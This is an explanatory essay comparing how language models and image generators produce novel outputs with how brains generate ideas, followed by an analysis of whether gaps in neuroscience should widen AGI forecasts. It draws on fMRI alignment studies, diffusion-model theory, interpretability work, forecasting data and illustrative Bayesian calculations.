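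None of these systems decided on its own that a new field or question was worth pursuing. The enzyme agent came closest, because it had only a broad instruction and chose its own lead. But the evidence can't show that models are unable to choose good questions, since almost nobody asked them to. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested had more freedom than most, and they failed even though people had given them good questions.

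## Do AI systems produce new ideas in the way that brains do?

AI systems probably do not produce new ideas in the way that brains do, but it is hard to say exactly how they differ because nobody knows the steps by which a brain produces an idea. Some comparisons are possible. Language models represent everyday objects somewhat as brains do during a creative task, and they can plan a rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it. For one kind of image generator, researchers can explain where new images come from in far more detail than anyone can explain where a human idea comes from.

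*Creativity in AI* (2024), a review of the field, finds that most research on machine creativity judges the product, although the process may matter as much or more. *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (2026) argues that judging outputs does not show how creativity arises within a system.

### Matching models to brains

Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, made what they believe is the first direct comparison of language models and brains during a creative thinking task. They used existing fMRI scans of 170 people and excluded eight because of missing answers, ignored instructions or incompatible scans. In the alternate uses task (AUT), participants thought of uses for objects and reported only their most original idea for each. In a control task, they named a typical physical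 property of each object. For a kite, one person answered "a paper to write on" in the first task and "rectangular" in the second.

The researchers gave the same instructions to language models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), then compared the models' internal activity with activity in the brain's default mode network (DMN) and executive control network (ECN).

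A brain scan and a model's activity are different kinds of data, so the researchers couldn't compare them directly. Instead, they compared which pairs of objects produce similar activity in each. The table gives a toy example with invented numbers, where 0 means that two objects produce the same pattern of activity and higher numbers mean that the patterns differ more.

| Pair of objects | Brain | Model A | Model B |
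|---|---|---|---|
| Brick and shoe | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shoe and kite | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Brick and kite | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Alignment depends only on the order of the numbers. Model A puts the three pairs in the same order as the brain, so its alignment is 1. Model B reverses the order and gets −1. In the real study, each person saw about 23 objects per task, which makes 253 pairs.

Brain scans are noisy, so even two people's patterns match poorly. The researchers therefore divided each score by a "noise ceiling", which measures how well one person's pattern matches the average pattern of everyone else. If a model's raw score is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.10, the final score is 0.5. This means the model's match is half as good as one person's match with everyone else, not that the model reproduces half of what the brain does.

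Across 24 models, alignment with the DMN was higher for larger models (a correlation of 0.55) and for models that did better on the AUT (0.52). But the researchers calculated these two figures differently. A model produces a list of numbers for each token in its instructions, and the researchers needed one list per object, so they could either use the last token's list or average the lists for all the tokens. The correlation with size comes from using the last token, and the correlation with AUT scores comes from averaging. Each correlation is weaker with the other method.

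Larger models seem to align better with the DMN, but it is not clear that more creative ones do. The correlation with size is slightly stronger when calculated from ranks instead of raw numbers (0.65), and it holds after correcting for the choice of each model's best-matching layer. For AUT scores, the rank correlation is only 0.26, which is not statistically significant, and leaving out the smallest model reduces the ordinary correlation from 0.52 to 0.40.

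#### Is the match about creativity?

Ismayilzada and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between size and DMN alignment in the control task. They found no positive correlation in a network that mainly handles movement and touch, and none when they replaced the instructions with a blank or a row of # characters. They conclude that the effect depends on both a creative task and a brain network involved in creativity.

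That conclusion is a bit too strong, because finding a correlation in one task and not in another does not show that the tasks differ. With only 24 models, a gap as large as the one between correlations of 0.55 and 0.09 would arise by chance about one time in 11, according to a rough calculation that ignores the overlap in models.

The level of alignment is also a problem for the creative interpretation, because in most configurations it was about the same in the two tasks. For the DMN, using the last token, the median was 0.44 in the creative task and 0.34 in the control task, but 12 of the 24 models aligned better in the creative task and the other 12 in the control task. Perhaps the models mostly match how people represent the objects themselves. People need to know what a kite is both to call it rectangular and to suggest writing on it.

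The correlations are clearest when a model has read its instructions but has not yet written anything, and they weaken once it generates answers. This may be partly because the study mixed different families of models, since the correlation with size remained very strong among five models from Google's Gemma family. But the main result compares people who are thinking of ideas with models that have only read the question.

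The researchers also compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, that had different training. They split the human answers into more and less creative ones at an average rating of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so even "more creative" answers could have fairly low ratings. While generating answers, a version trained for creativity aligned with brain activity from the more creative answers but not reliably with activity from the less creative ones. A version trained on step-by-step reasoning aligned negatively with activity from the more creative answers, meaning that it tended to represent objects as different when the brain represented them as alike.

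If this result holds up, training models to reason could make them worse at thinking of varied ideas, but the details give reason to be cautious about it.

The creativity-trained version's likely range was −0.05 to 0.50 for the more creative answers and −0.26 to 0.30 for the less creative ones, so the two ranges overlap a lot. The reasoning version's negative result disappears with a lower dividing line, and it did not recur in a similar model from the Qwen family. The contrast between the versions may also partly reflect length, because the median answer was 852 words for the reasoning version and 28 for the creativity version. The researchers warn that the evidence is correlational.

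Alignment between a model and a brain is evidence about how the model represents things. Even perfect alignment would not establish that the two use the same procedure, because many procedures can work on the same representation. For example, two cash registers could both store prices as decimal digits, yet to total six tins of beans, one might add the price six times while the other multiplies it by six.

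### An image generator that researchers can explain

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) works out how one type of diffusion model, a kind of image generator, produces new images. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to images in stages until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse each stage. To make a new image, it starts with fresh noise and removes it step by step.

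In theory, a model that learned this task perfectly could never make anything new. At each step, the ideal calculation works out how probable it is that the current noisy picture came from each training image. It then changes the picture in the direction

Σ *Wᵢ* × (*a xᵢ* − *φ*),

where *φ* is the current picture, *xᵢ* is a training image, *a* allows for the way noise fades the image, and *Wᵢ* is the probability that *φ* came from *xᵢ*. Each training image pulls the picture towards itself. As the picture gets closer to one of them, that image's probability rises and its pull gets stronger, until the result is an exact copy. Any originality must therefore come from the model's failure to learn its task perfectly.

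Kamb and Ganguli attribute the failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The network updates each pixel using only a small patch around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere, so a patch away from the edges carries no information about its position. Each patch therefore moves towards whichever training patch it most resembles. One part of the picture can copy one training image while another part copies a different image, or a different place in the same one. The finished picture is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

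Suppose a model is trained on only two images, one all black and one all white. An ideal model could produce only those two. A model limited to patches of three pixels by three can produce any picture in which each pixel has the same colour as most of the patch around it. This includes a black stripe two pixels wide on a white background, but not a single black pixel, because the other eight pixels in its patch are white. The number of pictures this model can produce grows exponentially with the size of the image.

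The theory predicts the individual pictures a network produces. Kamb and Ganguli gave their equations and a trained network the same starting noise, after setting the patch size at each stage to suit the network. They tested two network designs on small images of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The median *r*² between prediction and result ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, so the theory accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in a typical picture. It also predicted mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture cannot affect how many legs appear in another.

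The patch theory fits less well for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. Its median fit for these networks was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. Attention seems to turn the mosaic into more coherent objects, but Kamb and Ganguli don't have a full theory of how. Language models depend heavily on attention, so the patch theory can't simply be extended to them.

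None of the five accounts of human idea formation comes close to this standard. The replay account is the most similar, since it also describes known elements combining in new arrangements, but it cannot predict which use for a brick a particular person will think of next. The image generator has no step that looks for novelty or checks whether a picture makes sense. Trousers with three legs are original, but they score close to zero on Simonton's formula because they are hardly any use.

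### A workspace inside language models

Researchers at Anthropic report a different kind of resemblance to the brain. According to global workspace theory, specialised circuits do most of the brain's work unconsciously. A small amount of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that makes it available to many circuits at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that Claude has developed something with a similar function.

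The researchers looked for internal activity that makes the model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They measured how small changes in activity affect the model's output, averaged over a thousand texts, which gave them a pattern of activity for each word. At any moment only a few dozen of these patterns are noticeably active, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

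The evidence is causal because the researchers could replace one pattern with another. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, though neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements worked on 70% of 50 questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

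An experiment on rhyme is closer to creativity. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night". The pattern for "fight" was active before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended with "morning light". The word before the rhyme had changed too, so the model had been choosing words to fit an ending it had not yet written.

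Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the most active patterns. The model could still judge grammar and classify the sentiment of a text, but it became much worse at completing analogies and writing sonnets, falling well below a smaller Claude model. A narrower suppression only slightly reduced the quality of its stories. Some kinds of creative writing therefore seem to need the workspace more than others, although the two results are hard to compare because the suppression differed.

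A shared workspace could plausibly help a model combine distant ideas, since a concept in it is available for many uses. But these experiments mostly measured accuracy or quality, so they provide little evidence about originality. They also don't explain why some concepts enter the workspace and others don't, and accounts of the brain leave much the same question open.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, discuss the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call the discovery a landmark but point out large differences between the model and the brain. Signals in the brain travel in loops that can sustain a thought without outside input. A language model passes signals through its layers in one direction for each token, although it can use the text it has already written. Anthropic and the two neuroscientists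 have some stake in the comparison succeeding, but the experiments on rhyme and suppression are informative even if the analogy with consciousness is wrong.

### Comparing the procedures

The neuroscientist Jaan Aru argues, in *Artificial intelligence and the internal processes of creativity*, that people and AI systems can produce similar things by different internal processes. He bases this on the biology behind human creativity and on the experience of creating. He is almost certainly right that brains and AI systems differ physically, and nobody has shown that models have anything like that experience. Showing that the steps of the creative process differ is harder, because we would need to know those steps in both people and AI systems.

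The table separates what researchers have measured, or know from a model's design, from what they only conjecture.

| Part of the process | People | Language models | Measured | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during life | Experience keeps changing the brain's connections | A conversation leaves the connections unchanged | The difference itself | That it limits invention |
| Memory | People recall past events, imperfectly | The current text stays available, but the network keeps no record of past conversations | The difference in storage | That the two search memory differently |
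| Generating ideas | The DMN is active and resting brains replay experience | Models represent objects partly as the DMN does and can plan ahead | Some similarity in representation | Any similarity in the steps |
| Evaluating ideas | The ECN probably contributes | Models show some signs of monitoring themselves | Signs of monitoring in Claude | That models lack a proper internal judge |
| Motivation | Bodily needs, pleasure and pain affect what people do | A model has no body and mostly responds to input | The lack of a body | That invention needs such motives |
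| Choosing a problem | Nobody knows how people do it | People usually supply the problem | Nothing comparable | Any likeness or difference |

The difference in learning may matter most for long projects. A mathematician who spends a year failing to prove something comes away with different habits and perhaps new concepts, while a language model starts its next conversation with the same connections as before. The model can read notes from earlier attempts, and AlphaEvolve keeps its best programs in a database, so the overall system can build on past work. It is an open question whether notes are a good enough substitute for learning.

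Dehaene and Naccache note that a model has equal access to all the earlier text in a conversation. That should make it better than a person at using a detail from page 3 on page 300. But it lacks a person's lasting memory of particular events, and the replay experiments suggest that people may build new ideas from such memories.

*Artificial Creativity* (Chávez-Autor, 2025) offers the most detailed conjecture about evaluation. It compares most language models to a brain with a default mode network (DMN) but no executive control network (ECN), because they have no internal mechanism for evaluating the text they generate or controlling how widely they search. The paper proposes adding a critic that scores each idea and a controller that adjusts the model's "temperature", a setting for how random its choices are. It reports no new data and describes the parallels with the brain as functional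 analogies.

Some evidence counts against the claim that models have no internal judge. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's workspace can register a bug in code it is reading, and that the word "damn" can become active when the model fails to suppress a thought. However, noticing an error is very different from recognising a promising theory.

Chávez-Autor's controller doesn't obviously resemble human search either. It makes the search more random after an idea that scores better than expected and less random after one that scores worse. People listing associations with a word mostly do something closer to the opposite, moving to a new meaning of the word when the current one stops producing answers.

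The least informative comparisons between people and AI models are those of motivation and choice of problem. Curiosity, ambition or boredom may lead a person to a question that nobody assigned, and a model without a body presumably has no hunger or pain to drive it. But training also shapes what a model tends to pursue, and no experiment discussed here tests whether choosing good problems requires human-like motives.

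### Is being unlike a brain evidence against creativity?

The standard definition of creativity concerns only the product, so AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices meets it whether or not a brain could have found the method in the same way. A stricter definition could also require a human-like process or experience, as Aru's emphasis on internal processes might suggest, but a machine that didn't meet it could still invent a great deal.

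A machine's differences from the brain would be evidence against its ability to invent if machines that can invent were more like brains than machines that can't. There is little sign of this so far. Models that have solved open mathematical problems mostly differ from the brain in the same ways as models that have failed at them. For example, both kinds lack a body, and their connections stay fixed during a conversation.

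A better argument on the other side starts from the fact that brains are the only systems known to carry out the whole process of invention, from choosing a problem to recognising the answer. We can reasonably guess that a person who does one part well can do related parts, because human abilities tend to go together. That guess is much less safe for a machine that works differently. For example, AI agents did all the engineering for two AI research projects but made no substantial progress on the research questions. A high AUT score is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

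The differences between AI systems and brains are therefore a reason to test each ability separately, but not to discount a result that has passed a reliable check. They matter most where direct evidence is scarce, as with choosing problems or forming new concepts over a long project. Even there, they are only weak evidence that a system lacks the ability, because nobody knows which features of the brain those abilities require. For the same reason, a model's alignment with the default mode network (DMN) is weak evidence that the model can invent.

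## Do the gaps in neuroscience undermine confident AGI forecasts?

The gaps in neuroscience are a reason to distrust any forecast that confines AGI to a narrow range of dates, whether early or late, but not a reason to think that AGI is far away.

People who argue about whether gaps in neuroscience undermine AGI forecasts tend to mix up three claims. The first is that nobody can build what nobody understands, which is false as a general rule. The second is more modest: without a theory of invention, nobody can tell whether today's AI systems lack something invention requires, so forecasts should have wide uncertainty ranges. The third, from the other side of the debate, is that ignorance about the brain is irrelevant because forecasters can measure AI progress directly. This third claim is roughly right if AGI means doing tasks that people set, but more doubtful if AGI also has to invent.

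### Can people build what they do not understand?

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) gives a well-known version of the argument that AGI has to wait for brain science. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" in about 2045, when machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind. They replied that faster computers are not enough, because somebody also has to create the software. They think this requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

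Allen and Greaves expect that understanding to come slowly because of what they call the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, Allen and Greaves write that neuroscientists find more variation among neurons the closer they look, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more.

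Their argument allows for other routes. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of it by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Duplicating a brain would require knowing how its parts behave as well as how they connect. Creating an equivalent from scratch looked unlikely because AI research was far from doing so and did not seem to be accelerating.

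AI Impacts concluded that it could not evaluate these claims about speed because the article gave too little support for them. The claim about AI research is the most outdated. It was a judgement about the field in 2011, and it is weak evidence now that AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians could not. Without it, the argument shows at most that the two brain-based routes are slow.

Allen and Greaves also observed that major conceptual breakthroughs do not arrive when people predict them. That seems right, but it supports an uncertain forecast better than it supports their conclusion that the singularity was very far off.

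Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports an argument that compares the brain to a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also need to know how the parts work together. This is a good argument against simulating a brain from its wiring diagram alone, and Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment supports it. But people can fly without simulating a bird. The Wright brothers needed to understand lift and control, which they could study with model wings in a wind tunnel. Building AGI would similarly require some understanding of invention, which need not come from studying the brain.

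#### Kurzweil's reply

The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes Kurzweil's reply, in which he argues that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain looks. Specifying each of its roughly 100 trillion connections separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome is far smaller, and Kurzweil says the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome does. He reasons that the rest of the brain's complexity must come from repeating the same patterns many times and from learning, which AI systems can also do.

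Kurzweil estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that the half used for the brain is equivalent to a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers attacked this estimate in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He says the genome contains molecular tools and rules that make cells respond to their surroundings, not the brain's design, and that a brain develops through cell interactions that biologists mostly do not understand. If Myers is right, an engineer could not read the brain's design off the genome, however short the genome is.

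Even if Kurzweil's estimate is right, it limits only the length of the design. Finding the design could still be hard, because 25 million bytes is 200 million bits, which allows for 2^200,000,000 different designs. Even short designs can be hard to find. For example, Strassen's method for multiplying matrices fits on an index card, but nobody found it until 1969.

Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted to learn what its modules do and use that to guide AI research. He added that much of AI had already progressed without much insight into how brains do similar things, a point that has held up much better than the genome argument.

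#### Evolution and training

Evolution is the clearest case of building without understanding, since it produced brains that can invent without any theory of invention to guide it. Engineers who train neural networks do something similar. They choose a network's design, its training data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the network does better. Anthropic's researchers had to discover after training how Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it, because nobody had written down those steps.

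This refutes the general rule that building something requires understanding it, but it does not show that building AGI this way will be quick. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people, though that doesn't tell us how much computing the process represents. Training also needs a measure of success, and research ideas are harder to score than proofs. A program can check a proof in seconds, but reviewers of AI-written research ideas changed their minds once somebody had done the experiments.

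Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, goes further and argues that building brain-like AGI would be much easier than understanding the brain. One of his examples is a small group of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The mechanism is very complicated, but its only output is a rhythm, and Byrnes says he could program one in a single line of code.

He thinks this is true of useful circuits in general. If a circuit helps an animal, there should be an understandable reason, and an engineer who knows the reason can write quite different code that does the same job. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point about artificial ears, which about 200,000 people had when he wrote. They reproduce enough of what a natural ear does for most practical purposes, without simulating it in detail.

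Byrnes even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. A reader objected that he was not comparing like with like. Byrnes agreed that one particular behaviour of the worm, such as fleeing from a predator, would be much easier to explain than human intelligence. But he expects it to be harder to explain everything that the worm's neurons do to help it survive, including responses that might matter only once in several generations. With human intelligence, researchers at least know which abilities they want to explain.

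But knowing which ability we want doesn't tell us what to program. We can specify what a rhythm generator should produce much more precisely than what a brain computes when it decides that an unproven theory is worth a year's work. Byrnes's argument therefore works best for functions that researchers can already describe, and they are least able to describe the parts of invention that matter most here.

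Byrnes expects vague knowledge of the brain's algorithms to turn into working AGI within a few decades, but he calls this a gut feeling without much justification. He acknowledges that plenty of neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries. He suspects they mean working out every calculation and how the cells carry it out, which someone building AGI would not need to do.

#### Deutsch and the missing idea

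The physicist David Deutsch also thinks that AGI requires prior understanding, but he does not expect neuroscience to provide it. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he argues that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as one likes, and a brain is a physical object. Yet he thought that AGI research had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 could program an AGI any better than Alan Turing could have.

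Deutsch blames this on bad philosophy. He thinks people are special because they can create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. This idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. The introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) summarises it as the view that scientific theories are "bold conjectures", which evidence can test but not supply. According to Deutsch, a researcher who tries to turn experience, rewards and punishments into ideas is working on the wrong problem. In the full version of the 2012 essay, *Creative blocks*, he adds that nobody can specify the ability to create explanations the way programmers specify what other software should do.

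Deutsch's objection about specification is serious. A programmer can specify a sorting program by describing a sorted list, but a complete description of the theory that will replace quantum mechanics would already be that theory. Training avoids part of this problem because it requires only a way to recognise a good answer. For example, a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody had thought of before. No comparable checker exists for explanations, so the objection is stronger for physics than for mathematics.

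Progress since 2012 fits Deutsch's essay rather badly. AlphaEvolve works by guessing and testing, and companies now train language models partly with rewards, the approach he compared to curing infections by balancing bodily humours. Deutsch could reply that people wrote AlphaEvolve's scorer, so the program tests its guesses only against their standards, while a person can also question the standards. That may be an important difference. But a sceptic who relies on it needs to say what a machine would have to do to show that it can question standards, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

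Deutsch does not think AGI has to be far away. He argues that because people can create explanations and apes can't, the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that the answer cannot be all that difficult and that we may be missing only one idea, though "it will have to be one of the best ideas ever". The argument has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, since a small change can be hard to find, and this one may work only on top of everything an ape's brain already does. But if Deutsch is right, the idea could come next year or next century, so a forecaster should be very unsure about the date.

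### Has anyone proved that learning will not work?

A proof that AGI is out of reach would make the state of neuroscience irrelevant. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, which means that the work required grows so quickly with problem size that no realistic computer could handle large cases. The paper concludes that any AI system built in the near future will be at best a "decoy".

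They imagine an engineer who has ideal conditions and can collect as many examples as she likes of human behaviour. Each example is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is what a person did in it. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*,

where *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of suitable ones in situation *s*, and *ε* is a small margin. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, a random guess succeeds 5% of the time, and the engineer's program only has to do slightly better. This is a very low standard, so a proof that nobody could meet it would be impressive.

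The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already know to be intractable. Someone receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program exists that predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. A machine that could solve the engineer's problem could also solve this one, because the person could give it the labelled strings and check whether the program it finds beats a coin toss on new strings. The engineer's problem is therefore at least as hard.

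Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* changes meaning. At first it describes human behaviour, but in the proof it can be almost any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from, including ones that have nothing to do with people. A machine might learn human behaviour perfectly well and still fail on strings labelled with a secret code.

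To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, although computers have done so since 2012. It would even show that a computer cannot feasibly learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that general type are hard.

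According to a summary of the theorem in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website, learning is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers always make such assumptions. A convolutional network, for example, is built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, which is true of photographs and helps the network learn from them. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Nearly every recorded chess move is legal, and nearly every sentence people write follows some grammar. Guerzhoy says a proof would have to account for this structure and for the assumptions that can be built into a learning system.

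One could defend the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption that no learner could work out from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because working memory holds so little. If they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps could go into the training data and make the problem easier. Predicting a message encrypted with somebody else's secret key is also a strange thing to require of AGI, since people without the key can't do it either.

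Guerzhoy argues only that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown human behaviour to be unlearnable in the relevant sense. He notes that nobody has shown it to be learnable either, and he does not claim that learning will produce AGI. The theorem therefore gives forecasters almost no reason to change their dates.

### Could today's systems lack an ingredient?

A wide forecast needs only the much weaker premise that, for all anyone yet knows, today's AI systems lack something invention requires. Forecasters have no list of the brain's steps to check machines against, so they have to judge machines by what they produce.

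*The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an essay from the software research company Galois, places the gap at what it calls the meso level. Neuroscientists know a lot about single neurons and a fair amount about which large regions contribute to which abilities, but much less about how the circuits in between carry out functions such as language, complex reasoning and memory for facts and events. The essay suggests that this gap may be the main obstacle to human-like AGI.

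It also lists ways in which real neurons differ from artificial ones. For example, a single human neuron can compute "exclusive or", which means responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. A basic artificial neuron cannot, but three of them joined together can. Such differences affect how many artificial neurons a machine needs and may well matter for efficiency, but they do not show that the machine lacks an ability.

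Galois concedes that AGI might come from networks that look little like a brain, just as engineers developed cars without obsessing over horse physiology. The missing theories would limit progress only if AGI had to work the way people do. A missing ingredient is still a reasonable possibility. Candidates include how the brain learns throughout life, chooses problems and forms new concepts, but nobody knows whether machines need to do any of these the same way.

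The weakness of this argument is that someone could make it whatever AI systems achieve, even after they have proved a thousand open theorems. To be useful in a forecast, it needs an estimate of the probability that something is missing and some idea of which results would change that estimate.

### What current forecasts assume

Many forecasters use no theory of the brain and instead extend a trend in what AI systems can do. The research group METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is about six doublings in 29 months. METR later cut some recent estimates by up to 20%, which makes little difference to a trend this steep.

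Allen and Greaves objected that such trends are not physical laws and can fail. Kurzweil replied by comparing them to a gas, which follows reliable laws as a whole even though nobody can predict where one molecule will go. He added that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement grew, and the broader trend in computing continued.

Kurzweil's trends mostly tracked the price and capacity of computers, so critics could object that faster hardware does not supply better software. That objection has little force against a forecast based on METR's measurements, because they reflect what the whole system can do, including any gains from better software.

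But a trend can only cover what people measure. Suppose the current task length is 16 hours and doubles every four months. It would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, after seven doublings, or a little over two years. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so it cannot yet measure any of this projected growth well. People also set the tasks, so a system could stay on the trend and finish a year's assigned work while remaining poor at deciding which work is worth a year's effort.

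The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, relies heavily on METR's measurements. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. The project's model uses such trends to forecast when AI could take over the coding at an AI company, then estimates how much this would speed up further research. The model doesn't require an account of how brains invent, but it does require an assumption about how quickly AI will gain "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. This skill is close to the ability to recognise a promising idea before testing it, which brain science does little to explain.

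Other forecasts collect people's judgements. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey of a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Anyone can take part on the forecasting website Metaculus, where about 1,800 to 1,900 people had answered each of the two main questions on general AI by 26 July 2026.

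| Forecast | What the AI system must do | Median date | Invention required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | As much as very good scientists and mathematicians do |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition | The same |
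| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a two-hour Turing test against expert questioning, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on knowledge and programming tests | October 2032 | None directly |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass an easier Turing test, do well on language puzzles and school mathematics, and play an old video game | August 2028 | None |

None of these definitions mentions the brain. Some respondents may have considered neuroscience, but the medians don't show their reasons. The neuroscience of invention hardly matters to the Metaculus questions, because a system could meet every condition without inventing anything. It matters more to the institute's question, which includes research jobs.

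The institute's median forecast of 2050 also implies less confidence than it appears to. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, as judged by most of the panel. Half of that probability falls by 2050, so their overall chance of AGI by then is only about 40%. The experts therefore did allow for uncertainty. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, so the 40% may even be too low.

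Definitions explain only some of the disagreement. Demis Hassabis defines AGI more strictly than the institute does, yet he forecasts it in five to ten years, well before the experts' median. A system that met his definition would presumably meet theirs too, so he and the typical expert must disagree about how fast AI will progress. They could disagree about whether current methods are missing anything, or about how soon somebody will find what is missing.

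### How much should the doubt change a forecast?

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on that disagreement. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 if today's methods have every ingredient they need, and a 10% chance if one is missing. Let *p* be the chance that one is missing. Then

P(AGI by 2032) = (1 − *p*) × 0.6 + *p* × 0.1.

The forecast is 45% if *p* is 0.3 and 25% if *p* is 0.7. Two people's forecasts can therefore differ by 20 percentage points just because one person takes the gaps in our knowledge more seriously.

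Machine inventions are evidence about *p*. Suppose the inventions that people have seen are four times as likely if nothing is missing as they are if something is. By Bayes' rule, the new chance that something is missing is

*p* / (*p* + 4 × (1 − *p*)).

| Chance that an ingredient is missing | Forecast for 2032 | Chance after counting the inventions | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.10 | 55% |
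| 0.7 | 25% | 0.37 | 42% |

The two forecasts now differ by about 14 points instead of 20. If the forecasters keep getting evidence of this strength, their forecasts will continue to converge without either of them learning anything about the brain.

The result depends heavily on the factor of four, which might be too high. Companies publicise their successes more than their failures, and GPT-6 Astra failed on most of the open problems on Epoch's list. Two theorems from the same model are also not independent evidence that nothing is missing, so a forecaster who multiplied by four for each, or 16 in total, would overstate the evidence.

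A bigger problem is that the inventions test for only some of the ingredients that might be missing. People chose nearly all the problems, so a system that was very bad at choosing them could have produced nearly all the same results. Suppose the 0.3 chance splits equally between a missing ingredient for solving problems and one for choosing them, and the inventions are evidence against only the first. The overall chance that something is missing then falls to about 0.21 instead of 0.10, and the forecast rises to 49% instead of 55%. A machine that picked its own research questions and got important answers would be much better evidence that nothing is missing than another hundred proofs of conjectures that people supplied.

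The calculation also leaves out several complications. More than one ingredient might be missing. The starting figure of 60% might already include some doubt about missing ingredients, in which case the formula counts that doubt twice. AI systems could help researchers find what is missing, so the two cases are not fully separate. Companies or governments might also slow development for unrelated reasons. If the definition of AGI does not require invention, an ingredient needed only for invention should not lower the forecast.

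### Ignorance is no reason to expect a late date

Another unknown behind the 10% figure is how hard the missing ingredient would be to find. An easy one might be a small change to how companies train their models, while a hard one might take decades of research. The next table separates the possibilities, again with invented numbers. The last row is for a forecaster who gives a 30% chance that nothing is missing, 35% that something easy is and 35% that something hard is.

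| What the forecaster believes | AGI by 2032 | 2033 to 2050 | After 2050 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Something easy is missing | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| Something hard is missing | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Unsure which | 25% | 37% | 38% |

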